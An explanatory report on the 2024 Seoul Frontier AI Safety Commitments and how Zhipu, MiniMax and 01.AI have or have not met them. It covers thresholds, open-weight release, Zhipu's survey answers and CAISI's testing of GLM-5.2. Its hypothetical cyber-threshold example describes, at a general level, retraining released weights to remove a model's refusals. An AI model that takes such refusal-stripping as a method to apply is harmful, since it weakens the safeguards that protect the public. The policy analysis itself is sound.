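# Chinese AI companies and the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

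## The Seoul commitments and the three Chinese signatories

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary pledges by AI developers on how they will handle the most serious risks of their most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen organisations had agreed to them by then, including one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, which now uses the name Z.ai abroad. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined by 7 February 2025, when the list reached twenty names.

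American and Chinese rivals signed the same text, which includes a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot reduce its risks enough. The pledges are voluntary, so the value of the Chinese signatures depends on what the three companies did next and what kind of companies they are. Two have become publicly listed developers of very large models, and the third has stopped training large general models of its own.

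### Frontier models, safety frameworks and thresholds

The commitments apply only to frontier AI. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), AGORA's archived copy of the text, defines this as very capable general-purpose models or systems that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This standard rises as the leading models improve. A model that qualified in May 2024 would not qualify today, and a company whose models trail well behind the leaders could argue that its promises never applied.

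Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework. The framework describes how the developer will test for severe risks and sets a threshold in advance, at which the developer will treat a severe risk as intolerable unless it has adequately reduced it. It also describes what the developer will do if a risk reaches that threshold.

Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will not tolerate a model that gives people without scientific training real help in producing a dangerous pathogen. Before releasing a model, the developer runs a dangerous-capability evaluation to test whether the model can give such help. Two groups of volunteers with no background in biology try to plan the work, one with the model and the other with only a search engine, and specialists grade the plans. The developer has already specified in its framework how large a gap between the groups' grades counts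 as crossing the threshold.

If the gap is that large, the developer adds safeguards. It might train the model to refuse such requests, filter questions and answers, and better protect the model's files from theft. Then it tests the model again, this time with people trying to get around the safeguards. It releases the model only if the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard brings the risk that low, it withholds the model and, in the extreme case, stops developing it.

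Much of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the model, which it doesn't with an open-weight release. Anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and run them on their own machines, where the developer's filters no longer apply and further training can weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The developer can't withdraw the release, so it has to do any testing it plans beforehand. All three Chinese signatories have released open-weight models, and such releases are still a large part of how Zhipu and MiniMax reach users.

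### The summit and the list

The Seoul summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Most of the meetings were virtual, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol and British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a session for world leaders on the first day, and ministers met on the second.

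*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government's press release accompanying the pledges, emphasised the signatories' geographic spread and singled out the Chinese and Emirati companies. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, contributed a statement about "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety" that did not mention a framework or thresholds. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledges in the same release and added that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

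The table gives every signatory by home country. The countries for the original sixteen come from TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*.

| Home country | Original signatories, 21 May 2024 | Added by 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| China | Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | none |
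| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | none |
| Canada | Cohere | none |
| France | Mistral AI | none |

The four later signatories joined with much less ceremony. The British government added them to its web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), where the update log for 7 February 2025 records only that organisations were added to the list. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, noticed the change the same day and asked the technology ministry about it, but got no reply. The companies may have agreed somewhat earlier, since the log gives only the date of the web page change.

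Signatories were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February. MiniMax and 01.AI appeared on the list only three days before that deadline.

The Chinese signatories also represent a narrow part of the country's AI industry. All three are start-ups from a group that the Chinese press calls the six little tigers of large models. The other three, Moonshot AI, Baichuan and StepFun, are not among the twenty signatories. Neither is DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model had driven down American technology shares a few weeks before the update. Alibaba and Tencent, which develop their own models and have invested in both Zhipu and MiniMax, did not sign either.

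### Zhipu

Tang Jie and Li Juanzi founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019 as an offshoot of Tsinghua University. It had more than 800 employees in 2024. It makes the GLM family of language models, and since July 2025 it has released them under a licence that lets anyone download, modify and sell them. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. The deadline for the safety frameworks promised at Seoul came a month later. Eleven American companies had made the same pledge as Zhipu.

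Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 8 January 2026. By mid-July its shares had risen twelvefold and its market value was about HK$730 billion, according to *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was far smaller, at 954 million yuan ($142 million), though this was nearly five times the amount a year earlier, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai's API Sales Surge in First Half*. Investors are valuing the company on what its models may become. In September it completed a financing round of about US$5 billion, which TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) linked to the next generation of GLM.

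Of the three, Zhipu would find it hardest to claim that its models fall short of the frontier. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* that Zhipu's June 2026 model, GLM-5.2, was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark. In September, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that GLM-5.3, the successor, was the most advanced open-weight model in cybersecurity, one of the fields where developers usually look for severe risk.

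Zhipu released its newest model, GLM-5.4, to paying subscribers on 23 November. It had not yet published the model's size, architecture or test results, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Subscribers also got GLM-5.1 first, in the spring, and the open release followed within weeks.

In July Tang told staff in an internal letter that Zhipu would put research on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most mental work) ahead of short-term income. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reports that "extreme safety governance" was one of four technical priorities in the letter, though naming a priority to staff is much less than publishing a threshold.

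### MiniMax

Former researchers from SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, founded MiniMax in Shanghai in 2021. It became known for the consumer apps Talkie and its Chinese counterpart Xingye, in which users chat with invented characters, and for the video generator Hailuo. Talkie went offline in the UK and Australia in November 2026, after reports that its characters had made sexual and degrading comments to children. MiniMax is smaller than Zhipu, with 415 employees and revenue of US$79 million in 2025. It listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026 (news agency 香港中通社, *中國AI初創企業MiniMax發布多模態生成模型H3*, 2026), one day after Zhipu.

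MiniMax's language models have grown quickly. The company released the weights of M3, which has 428 billion parameters, in June 2026, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *世界人工智能大會丨MiniMax展示M3 H3多模態模型* (2026). M4 followed on 3 December with 2.74 trillion parameters, more than six times as many. The business daily 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) counts M4 among open models and describes how companies could train it further on their own data once the weights are released. MiniMax places M4 at the front of both Chinese models and open models, as 信報's *AI丨MiniMax推新模型M4 算力約束下充分利用國產晶片* reported. This is a weaker claim than matching the best closed American models, and the difference could matter under the Seoul definition.

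The stock market has given MiniMax a strong reason to keep releasing models. On 22 October its shares closed at HK$160.70, below their initial offer price, giving the company a market value of HK$56.6 billion. 财新网's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026) linked the slump to a general fall in technology shares and the long wait for a strong new model. The shares rose more than 40% the day after the M4 launch. A company in that position would visibly lose market value by holding a model back, even if its framework required it to.

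### 01.AI

Kai-Fu Lee, a former executive at Google and Microsoft, founded 01.AI in Beijing in March 2023. Within eight months investors valued it at more than US$1 billion, largely because of Yi-34B, an open-weight model that beat Meta's Llama 2 on key tests. In October 2024 a later model, Yi-Lightning, put the company joint third among developers in a ranking that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, helped to run.

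01.AI no longer trains large general models. In January 2025 it moved most of its pre-training team and most of the engineers who ran its computing infrastructure to Alibaba Cloud, according to the technology site 虎嗅网's *零一万物放弃基座模型预训练，全面转向政企AI定制化服务* (2026). (Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text.) Lee denied at the time that he was selling the team.

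*Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 01.AI now adapts other developers' open-weight models and builds data software for businesses around them. Lee told 宋 (2026), in *对话李开复*, that the reasons were commercial. He described base models as a war of resources that a few companies will win, and said 01.AI had asked itself how much money it would need to come first and what its chances were.

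01.AI is still in business, with a little over 200 staff. Its audited revenue was 250 million yuan in 2025, according to an internal speech by Kai-Fu Lee reported in 虎嗅网's *零一万物三周年内部讲话* (2026). Lee also spoke of a stock market listing in 2027. In October 2026, state investors in Hangzhou put several hundred million yuan into the company, which will move its headquarters there, according to the business site 财经网's *杭州国资投资数亿元，李开复的零一万物加速冲刺IPO* (2026).

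01.AI announced the transfer of its pre-training team on 2 January 2025, five weeks before its name appeared on the Seoul list. By the time it was listed, it had given up most of the people who could have built a frontier model. Its commitment may therefore cover very little, unless a model it adapts from another developer's counts as its own, which the text of the commitments does not settle.

### Timeline

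- 21 May 2024: The UK and South Korea announce the Seoul commitments with sixteen signatories, including Zhipu.
- January 2025: 01.AI transfers most of its pre-training team to Alibaba Cloud. The United States puts Zhipu on the Entity List.
- 7 February 2025: The British government adds Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and NVIDIA to the list.
- 10 February 2025: The AI Action Summit opens in Paris. This is the deadline for signatories to publish their safety frameworks.
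- July 2025: Zhipu adopts the name Z.ai abroad and releases GLM-4.5.
- 8 and 9 January 2026: Zhipu and then MiniMax list in Hong Kong.
- June 2026: Zhipu releases GLM-5.2, and MiniMax opens the weights of M3.
- October 2026: 01.AI takes state investment from Hangzhou.
- 23 November 2026: GLM-5.4 becomes available to Zhipu's subscribers.
- 3 December 2026: MiniMax launches M4.

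## What a signatory promises, clause by clause

The Seoul text is less than a thousand words long. AGORA's archived copy has an opening passage, eight numbered commitments under three outcomes, and a few definitions that were originally footnotes. How much signatories promise depends on the wording. They "will" do some things and only "should" do others, and the phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight commitments.

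In the opening passage, signatories promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. This is the only promise with a date, and the passage doesn't specify the framework's length or format. Five days before the summit, Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson (2025) were still gathering current thinking on what a good framework should contain. Their paper, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, groups it under risk assessment, risk mitigation and governance.

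Signatories may change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publicly announce and explain the change. They also affirm existing good practices, including attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), guarding unreleased weights against theft, encouraging outsiders to report flaws, helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and reporting publicly what their models can and cannot do.

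### Outcome 1: assessing and limiting risk

Under **Commitment I**, a company promises to assess the risks of a frontier model throughout the model's life. It must do this before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". A company that tests nothing until the model is finished can therefore claim to comply, even though thieves could steal a dangerous model during training. The assessment should consider foreseeable misuse and how well the safeguards work. Where appropriate, it should also draw on evaluations by independent testers or the government of the country where the company is headquartered. Zhipu is headquartered in China, so the commitment does not oblige it to show a model to British or American testers.

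**Commitment II** is to set thresholds, check whether a model has crossed them and monitor how close it is. The company should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also take advice from trusted actors, including its home government as appropriate, and align the thresholds with international agreements that government has joined. This last condition added little in 2024. The main agreement on frontier risks, which China, the United States and Britain had all joined, was the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It names areas of concern such as cybersecurity and biotechnology but sets no thresholds.

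A footnote lets companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, by safeguards or by the setting in which people use the model. It adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but doesn't specify who should be able to make that assessment. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that the British technology ministry had already recommended something stricter. The ministry's guidance bases thresholds on "specific, testable observations", so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had breached one.

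Under **Commitment III**, the company promises to describe how it will choose and apply mitigations to keep risks within the thresholds. These include changes to the model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights.

**Commitment IV** is the strongest. The company sets out in advance what it will do if a risk reaches a threshold, and it continues developing and deploying the model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below its thresholds. A company may still go ahead with a model that has a dangerous capability if it believes its safeguards work, and it may resume a halted project once it finds a safeguard it considers good enough.

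Under this promise, the company that is under commercial pressure also sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the promise as a strong pre-commitment, but overstates its effect by saying it ensures that preventing emergencies comes before commercial pressure.

Under **Commitment V**, signatories promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four commitments, and to take new standards and research into account. It specifies no amount, so almost any safety budget would satisfy it.

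### Outcomes 2 and 3: accountability and transparency

**Commitment VI** is to adhere to the first five through internal measures, such as assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, an Effective Altruism Forum commentary that checked companies against each commitment soon after the announcement, set this one aside as too abstract to evaluate.

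**Commitment VII** is to be publicly transparent about the other six, with two exceptions. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, which is reasonable, since a full account of how a model helped someone break into a power grid would help attackers. It may also withhold sensitive commercial information if it judges that the harm from disclosure would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as its home government. A Chinese signatory could do this by reporting only to Beijing, and foreign governments might never learn that it had.

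**Commitment VIII** is to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the company's models, its framework and its adherence to that framework. The forum commentary points out that the company promises only to explain whether outsiders take part. A company could therefore keep the commitment by stating that no outside organisation does.

### What the text leaves to the company

Freshfields reads the thresholds as marking the risks that each company itself considers intolerable, so companies can set different ones. In the UK government's press release, the Chinese AI researcher Yi Zeng argued that thresholds have to be interoperable so that they protect other people as well as the company's own users, but the commitments don't require this. Two signatories could test the same model and make opposite decisions about releasing it without either breaking the commitments.

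The commitments do not specifically restrict open-weight release. The security promises concern "unreleased" weights, and Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute praised open models in the press release that announced their signatures. The commitments also have no separate rule for models that a company uses only internally, for example to help build its next model. The forum commentary describes this gap as regrettable, since much of the risk might come from such use.

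The commitments also name no one to judge compliance, and a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the consequences. According to *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by the campaign group PauseAI, Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and published a short safety report three weeks later. The report did not mention outside testers until 28 April, when Google added a reference to them without naming them. PauseAI concluded that Google had broken the spirit of Commitment I and the letter of Commitment VIII. Sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the commitments, Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute was among the testers.

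The case against Google under Commitment I is weak, because the commitment required Google to assess the model before deployment but set no date for publishing the results. The case under Commitment VIII is better, because reporters had asked Google directly about the British institute's involvement and got no answer. But nobody had the job of ruling on the dispute, since the text doesn't assign it to the two host governments or the later summits.

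The commitments also set no penalty for breaking them, although governments can add one by law. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but it remains unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

The text makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful, but some signatories have written one into their own policies. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic dropped its own pause commitment in February 2026, arguing that some promises make sense only if other companies match them (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, as the opening passage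 of the Seoul text requires, but the change is harder to reconcile with Commitment IV, where the promise to stop does not depend on what other companies do.

### Whether the commitments cover a developer that trails the leaders

The commitments cover only models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so whether they cover a Chinese model depends largely on how close it is to the best American models. Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and never by less than four months, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

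On the narrow reading, a model that is seven months behind does not match the most advanced models, so its developer has no obligations for it. The history of the wording gives this reading some support. The British government's 2023 definition of frontier AI, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, was almost the same but referred to "today's most advanced models", as did the Bletchley Declaration. The Seoul definition drops "today's", which makes it harder to argue that the standard was fixed when the companies signed. This is thin evidence, though, because "today's" could also refer to the day the definition is read.

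OpenAI, an American signatory, made a similar argument in 2025. Nolan reported that the company declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", given that other OpenAI models outperformed it on many benchmarks. If that argument is valid for a leading company, it should apply at least as well to a company that trails the leaders.

On the broad reading, "the most advanced models" are a group that includes the models of developers close behind the leader. The EU's AI Act uses a similar phrase in its definition of systemic risk. The drafters of the safety chapter in the accompanying code of practice wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed about five to fifteen companies would have obligations under it. That is more than the two or three companies that lead at any one time.

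The list of signatories also supports the broad reading. The two governments accepted companies such as Naver and Cohere, whose models were not leading the field in 2024 and which promised almost nothing on the narrow reading. Several of these companies acted as though the promise applied to them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists Naver, Cohere, G42 and Magic among the twelve companies that had published frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also treats all twenty signatories as having promised to publish.

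There is also a safety argument, which is that a model's danger depends on what people can do with it, not on its rank. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, while the leading American models scored above 150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after the Seoul summit, scored 130. So a model can trail the frontier and still be well ahead of the models the signatories had in mind when they made their promises.

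The size of the gap also depends on who measures it. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about four months, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The Seoul text doesn't specify a benchmark or how large a gap is allowed, so a company can choose the measure that suits it. It could advertise parity to customers but cite the gap when someone asks for its framework.

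A fixed threshold would be clearer. Laws most often define frontier models by the amount of computation used in training, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, and the EU's threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations. But that threshold might have exempted Zhipu in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Zhipu trained GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 with 4.4 × 10^24 operations each, less than half the EU figure. Chinese developers have had far less computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

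The narrow reading fits the definition better when the question is whether a company had to test a particular model, but it is a poor excuse for having no framework. Each signatory promised to publish one by a fixed date, and a threshold is only useful if it is set before a model reaches it. A developer a few months behind the leaders could reach the frontier with its next release, so it already needs thresholds.

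### A cyber threshold before an open-weight release

Suppose a developer plans to release the weights of an undisputed frontier model on 1 June. Under the developer's framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure. The forum commentary quotes a similar threshold from Google's 2024 framework.

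The developer has specified a test for this. Ten students with no training in hacking have a week to take over a replica of a power company's network with the model's help. Ten others try without the model. The model crosses the threshold if at least three students succeed with it and none succeed without it.

In April the developer runs the test, as Commitment I requires before deployment. Four students succeed with the model and none without it, so under Commitment II the model has crossed the threshold.

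The engineers apply the mitigations they described under Commitment III. They train the model to refuse help with attacks and add a filter on the company's servers that blocks such requests. When new groups of students use the model through those servers, none succeed. The engineers then test the version they intend to release openly, which has no filter. A colleague spends two days retraining a copy so that it stops refusing, and four students succeed again. Anyone who downloads the weights could do the same, so this is the kind of foreseeable misuse that Commitment I covers.

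Under Commitment IV, the developer can now sell access through its servers, where the remaining risk is below the threshold, but it has to withhold the weights. The promise not to deploy "at all" doesn't apply, because one form of deployment is safe enough by the developer's own standard. It would apply if students had also got past the filter and the engineers had found nothing better. The developer also has to protect the weights well, since a thief could retrain them too.

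Under the remaining commitments, the developer funds research into removing knowledge of attacks from its training data (V), and a named executive signs the decision to withhold the weights (VI). The developer announces that the model crossed its cyber threshold but leaves out the methods the students used, and it gives the full results to its home government (VII). It also says that an outside security firm repeated the test (VIII).

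A less careful developer with the same April results has several ways to release on time. It could raise the threshold from three students to five and publish a short explanation. It could declare that its model isn't frontier AI because it trails the leaders by five months. Critics could see and attack either move. But the developer could also skip the retraining test, count the refusals as an adequate safeguard and treat the results as commercially sensitive. On 1 June the public would then see only the weights and a statement that the model had passed its safety evaluation.

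Outsiders could then download the model, repeat the test and find that four students succeed. An open-weight model's capabilities are therefore easier to check than those of a model that stays on its developer's servers. But outsiders can run this check only after the developer can no longer withdraw the model, and the result wouldn't show what the developer knew in April.

| Commitment | What outsiders can check | What they usually have to take on trust |
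|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Whether the company published test results | Whether it tested before release, and how hard it tried to bring out dangerous abilities |
| II. Set thresholds | Whether the framework contains thresholds, reasons and examples | How close a model came to them |
| III. Choose mitigations | Whether the framework describes them, and how well a released model resists misuse | How secure the unreleased weights are |
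| IV. Act at a threshold | Whether the framework sets out a procedure | Whether a model crossed a threshold, and what the company then did |
| V. Keep investing | Published safety research | Budgets and staffing |
| VI. Internal accountability | Roles, if the company publishes them | Whether the people in those roles can stop a release |
| VII. Public transparency | What the company published | What it withheld, and what it told its government |
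| VIII. Outside involvement | Whether the company gave an explanation | Whether the explanation is complete, unless the outside testers confirm it |

### Publishing a framework and following it

The middle column of the table consists mostly of documents. An outsider can find out within an afternoon whether a company has published a framework, and checking whether it contains thresholds and a procedure for acting on them takes only a little longer. The right-hand column contains most of what would show whether the company follows the framework.

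In a study at the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve published frameworks and found commitments so loosely worded that an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. Phrases such as "may consider" are common even for decisions as serious as pausing development. The researchers scored what companies wrote, which they caution may not reflect actual practice.

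Earlier pledges give some reason for doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that companies had kept previous voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated, and worst on securing model weights. Companies may keep the promises that people can see, since outsiders can look for a watermark but can't inspect a company's internal security. Cost may also partly explain the pattern, because protecting weights against a determined thief is expensive.

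A company could also test its models carefully, hold back a dangerous one and never publish a framework. It would have broken its promise to publish one by the Paris summit while doing much of what the framework was for. A missing framework is therefore good evidence that the company broke that promise, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't test its models. To find out whether it does, outsiders have to look at the technical reports that come with its models, what its staff disclose and independent tests of the models.

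## What Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI published after signing

In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what signatories have released. METR counts only frameworks for managing severe risks, so a company can publish a good deal about safety and still have no entry. METR doesn't count IBM's summary of its existing governance practices, for example.

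Zhipu evidently does some safety work and has told outsiders a fair amount about it, but it has not published a framework that sets out which test result would stop a release. It has answered a detailed safety survey three times, and American and British government testers have examined one of its models. In August 2026 it delayed the release of a model's weights because the model was so good at hacking.

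### MiniMax and 01.AI

MiniMax and 01.AI joined late enough to have a fair excuse for missing the February 2025 deadline, but not for still having no framework in December. METR had also made writing one easier by drafting example frameworks, including one for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier.

The surveys that reveal most about Zhipu don't cover MiniMax or 01.AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety about twice a year and sends them a questionnaire. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, including Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

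MiniMax's lack of a safety framework is serious because the company is still training much larger models. If it releases the weights of M4, its newest model, before setting risk thresholds, any framework will come too late for it.

01.AI now adapts other developers' models instead of training its own, so its safety framework would have less to cover. A short one could set out which models the company will adapt, how it retests them afterwards and what work it would turn down.

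### Zhipu's three answers about its framework

One question in the survey is for companies that signed the Seoul commitments. They report the status of their safety framework by choosing one of four options: no official framework published yet, published with implementation in progress, published and substantially implemented, or published and fully implemented.

The Future of Life Institute released Zhipu's first set of answers in July 2025. The second set is in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, and the third is in the July 2026 edition.

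| Question | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the status of your safety framework? | Published, implementation in progress | Published, implementation in progress | No official framework published yet |
| Do you have a plan for keeping advanced AI safe and controllable? | Yes, internally | No, but working on it | Yes, internally |
| Must you notify authorities if a model exceeds your threshold for unacceptable risk? | Yes, the regulator only | Yes, the regulator only | Yes, the regulator only |
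| How many technical safety staff do you have? | Confidential | 20 to 30 | 10 or more |

Zhipu's first two answers about the framework contradict METR's list, but its third agrees with it. The Future of Life Institute separately found in 2026 that Zhipu had no published framework. The 2025 answers were therefore almost certainly wrong about publication, although Zhipu may have had something in mind when it gave them.

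### Why the answer may have changed

Zhipu left the survey's box for clarifications empty, so its reasons can only be inferred. The simplest explanation is that the form had no accurate option for a company that was putting an internal framework into practice but had never released it. Such a company could choose "published", which would overstate its openness, or "no official framework published", which would leave out the internal work. Zhipu may have chosen the first in 2025 and the second in 2026 while its practice stayed much the same.

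In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged Zhipu to publicise its "full safety framework", but told DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to establish one first. This suggests that its reviewers believed Zhipu already had some kind of framework. By July 2026 the Institute was advising all three companies to publish a full framework.

Zhipu may also have counted another document, such as a general governance statement, that METR would reject as it rejected IBM's. The word "official" in the first option allows for that. Different employees may also have filled in the form each time. The answers about a plan for advanced AI went from yes to no and back to yes within a year, which looks more like inconsistent form-filling than a company abandoning one plan and writing another.

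Zhipu's stock market listing between the second and third surveys could also have contributed, because a listed company has more reason to have lawyers check its public statements. There is no direct evidence that it did.

It is less likely that Zhipu published a framework and later withdrew it. METR tracked the signatories throughout and had no framework for Zhipu in December 2025, the month the company's second "published" answer appeared.

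Carelessness and an awkward survey form are enough to explain Zhipu's 2025 answers, and both are good reasons not to rely on its other survey answers without outside evidence. Deliberate deception is hard to rule out, since the answers made Zhipu look better than it was. But a lie would have been odd, because anyone could refute it by asking for the document, and Zhipu corrected the record seven months later in a survey it was free to ignore.

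### What else Zhipu told the Institute

**Staff.** In December 2025 Zhipu counted 20 to 30 technical people across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. (Post-training is the later stage of building a model, when developers shape its behaviour and skills.) In 2026 it listed only a "Safety Center" of ten or more. Zhipu may have counted fewer teams rather than cut staff, since the evaluation and post-training teams no longer appear. The centre works on immediate product safety, such as filters and defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Zhipu was also asked about dangerous-capability evaluations and longer-term research, but listed neither.

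**Notifying regulators.** Zhipu reported in all three surveys that its policy requires it to tell the regulator promptly if its tests show that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI answered each time that it had no such written policy.

The survey defines the threshold as a level of risk that bars deployment under the company's own framework. Taken literally, Zhipu's answer means it has such a threshold and hasn't published it. But the Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese law already requires companies to report incidents, and Zhipu may have had that duty in mind.

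Zhipu says it has an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence safe and controllable. In July 2025 it declined to publish the plan because its models had not reached that level. A year later, its reason was that the field was developing quickly and many uncertainties remained. Both are reasons to expect the plan to change, but the Seoul text allows for revisions, so neither is a strong reason to keep it secret.

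The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the unseen plan little credit. They called deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". The same criticism appears word for word under Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, so it is probably a judgement about Chinese developers in general more than about Zhipu specifically.

**Emergencies.** The survey lists five parts of an emergency response:

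- the ability to return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours
- the ability to tighten safeguards quickly
- a live drill in the past year
- a written plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock rota
- 24-hour contacts with government agencies for particular risks

Zhipu claimed four of the five measures in July 2025, all except the drill, and all five in 2026. It selected them from a preset list and supplied no documents. The first two work only on servers that Zhipu controls, not on downloaded copies of its models.

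**Outside testing.** For the December 2025 edition, Zhipu reported that CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, had tested its model for "general safety issues" before release. The Future of Life Institute praised Zhipu for letting outside testers publish their results without censorship. In 2026, Zhipu said it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before release.

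The forms for both editions list GLM-4.6 as Zhipu's model, and if both sets of answers were about that model, they would contradict each other. But OpenAI and Google answered the 2026 questions for newer models than the ones listed on the form, so Zhipu probably did too. In that case, it had outside testing for one model and none for a later, more capable one. The Seoul commitments ask companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so this is not a clear breach.

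**Retraining tests.** The survey also asks whether a company trains its model to excel at dangerous tasks before release, to find out how much harm a determined user could do with it. This matters most for open-weight models. In July 2025 Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had run such tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks, persuasion and political content. In 2026 it reported tests in at most two areas and named only one, which combines deceptive behaviour with autonomy. It no longer listed cyber attacks, and two months later it announced a model whose hacking ability had surprised its developers.

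### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

Government testing provides a check on Zhipu that doesn't depend on its survey answers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the model's release, and published the results on 17 July (CAISI, 2026).

The testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own servers, using the settings Zhipu recommends. They first reproduced two of Zhipu's own benchmark scores to check their set-up. For the mathematics tests, they also used a prompt supplied by Zhipu, without which the model scored 5 to 10% lower. These steps make it unlikely that a poor set-up lowered the model's results.

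To compare models that had taken different tests, CAISI used a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* gets a capability score θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty score δ*ⱼ*. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If the two scores are equal, the model has an even chance of solving the task. A computer then finds the scores that best fit all the results, which for overall capability came from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. On the scale CAISI uses in its charts, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher would have odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance.

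On this measure, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its overall capability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its cyber capability was close to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. Its results on individual benchmarks, reported in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), are more uneven than those averages suggest.

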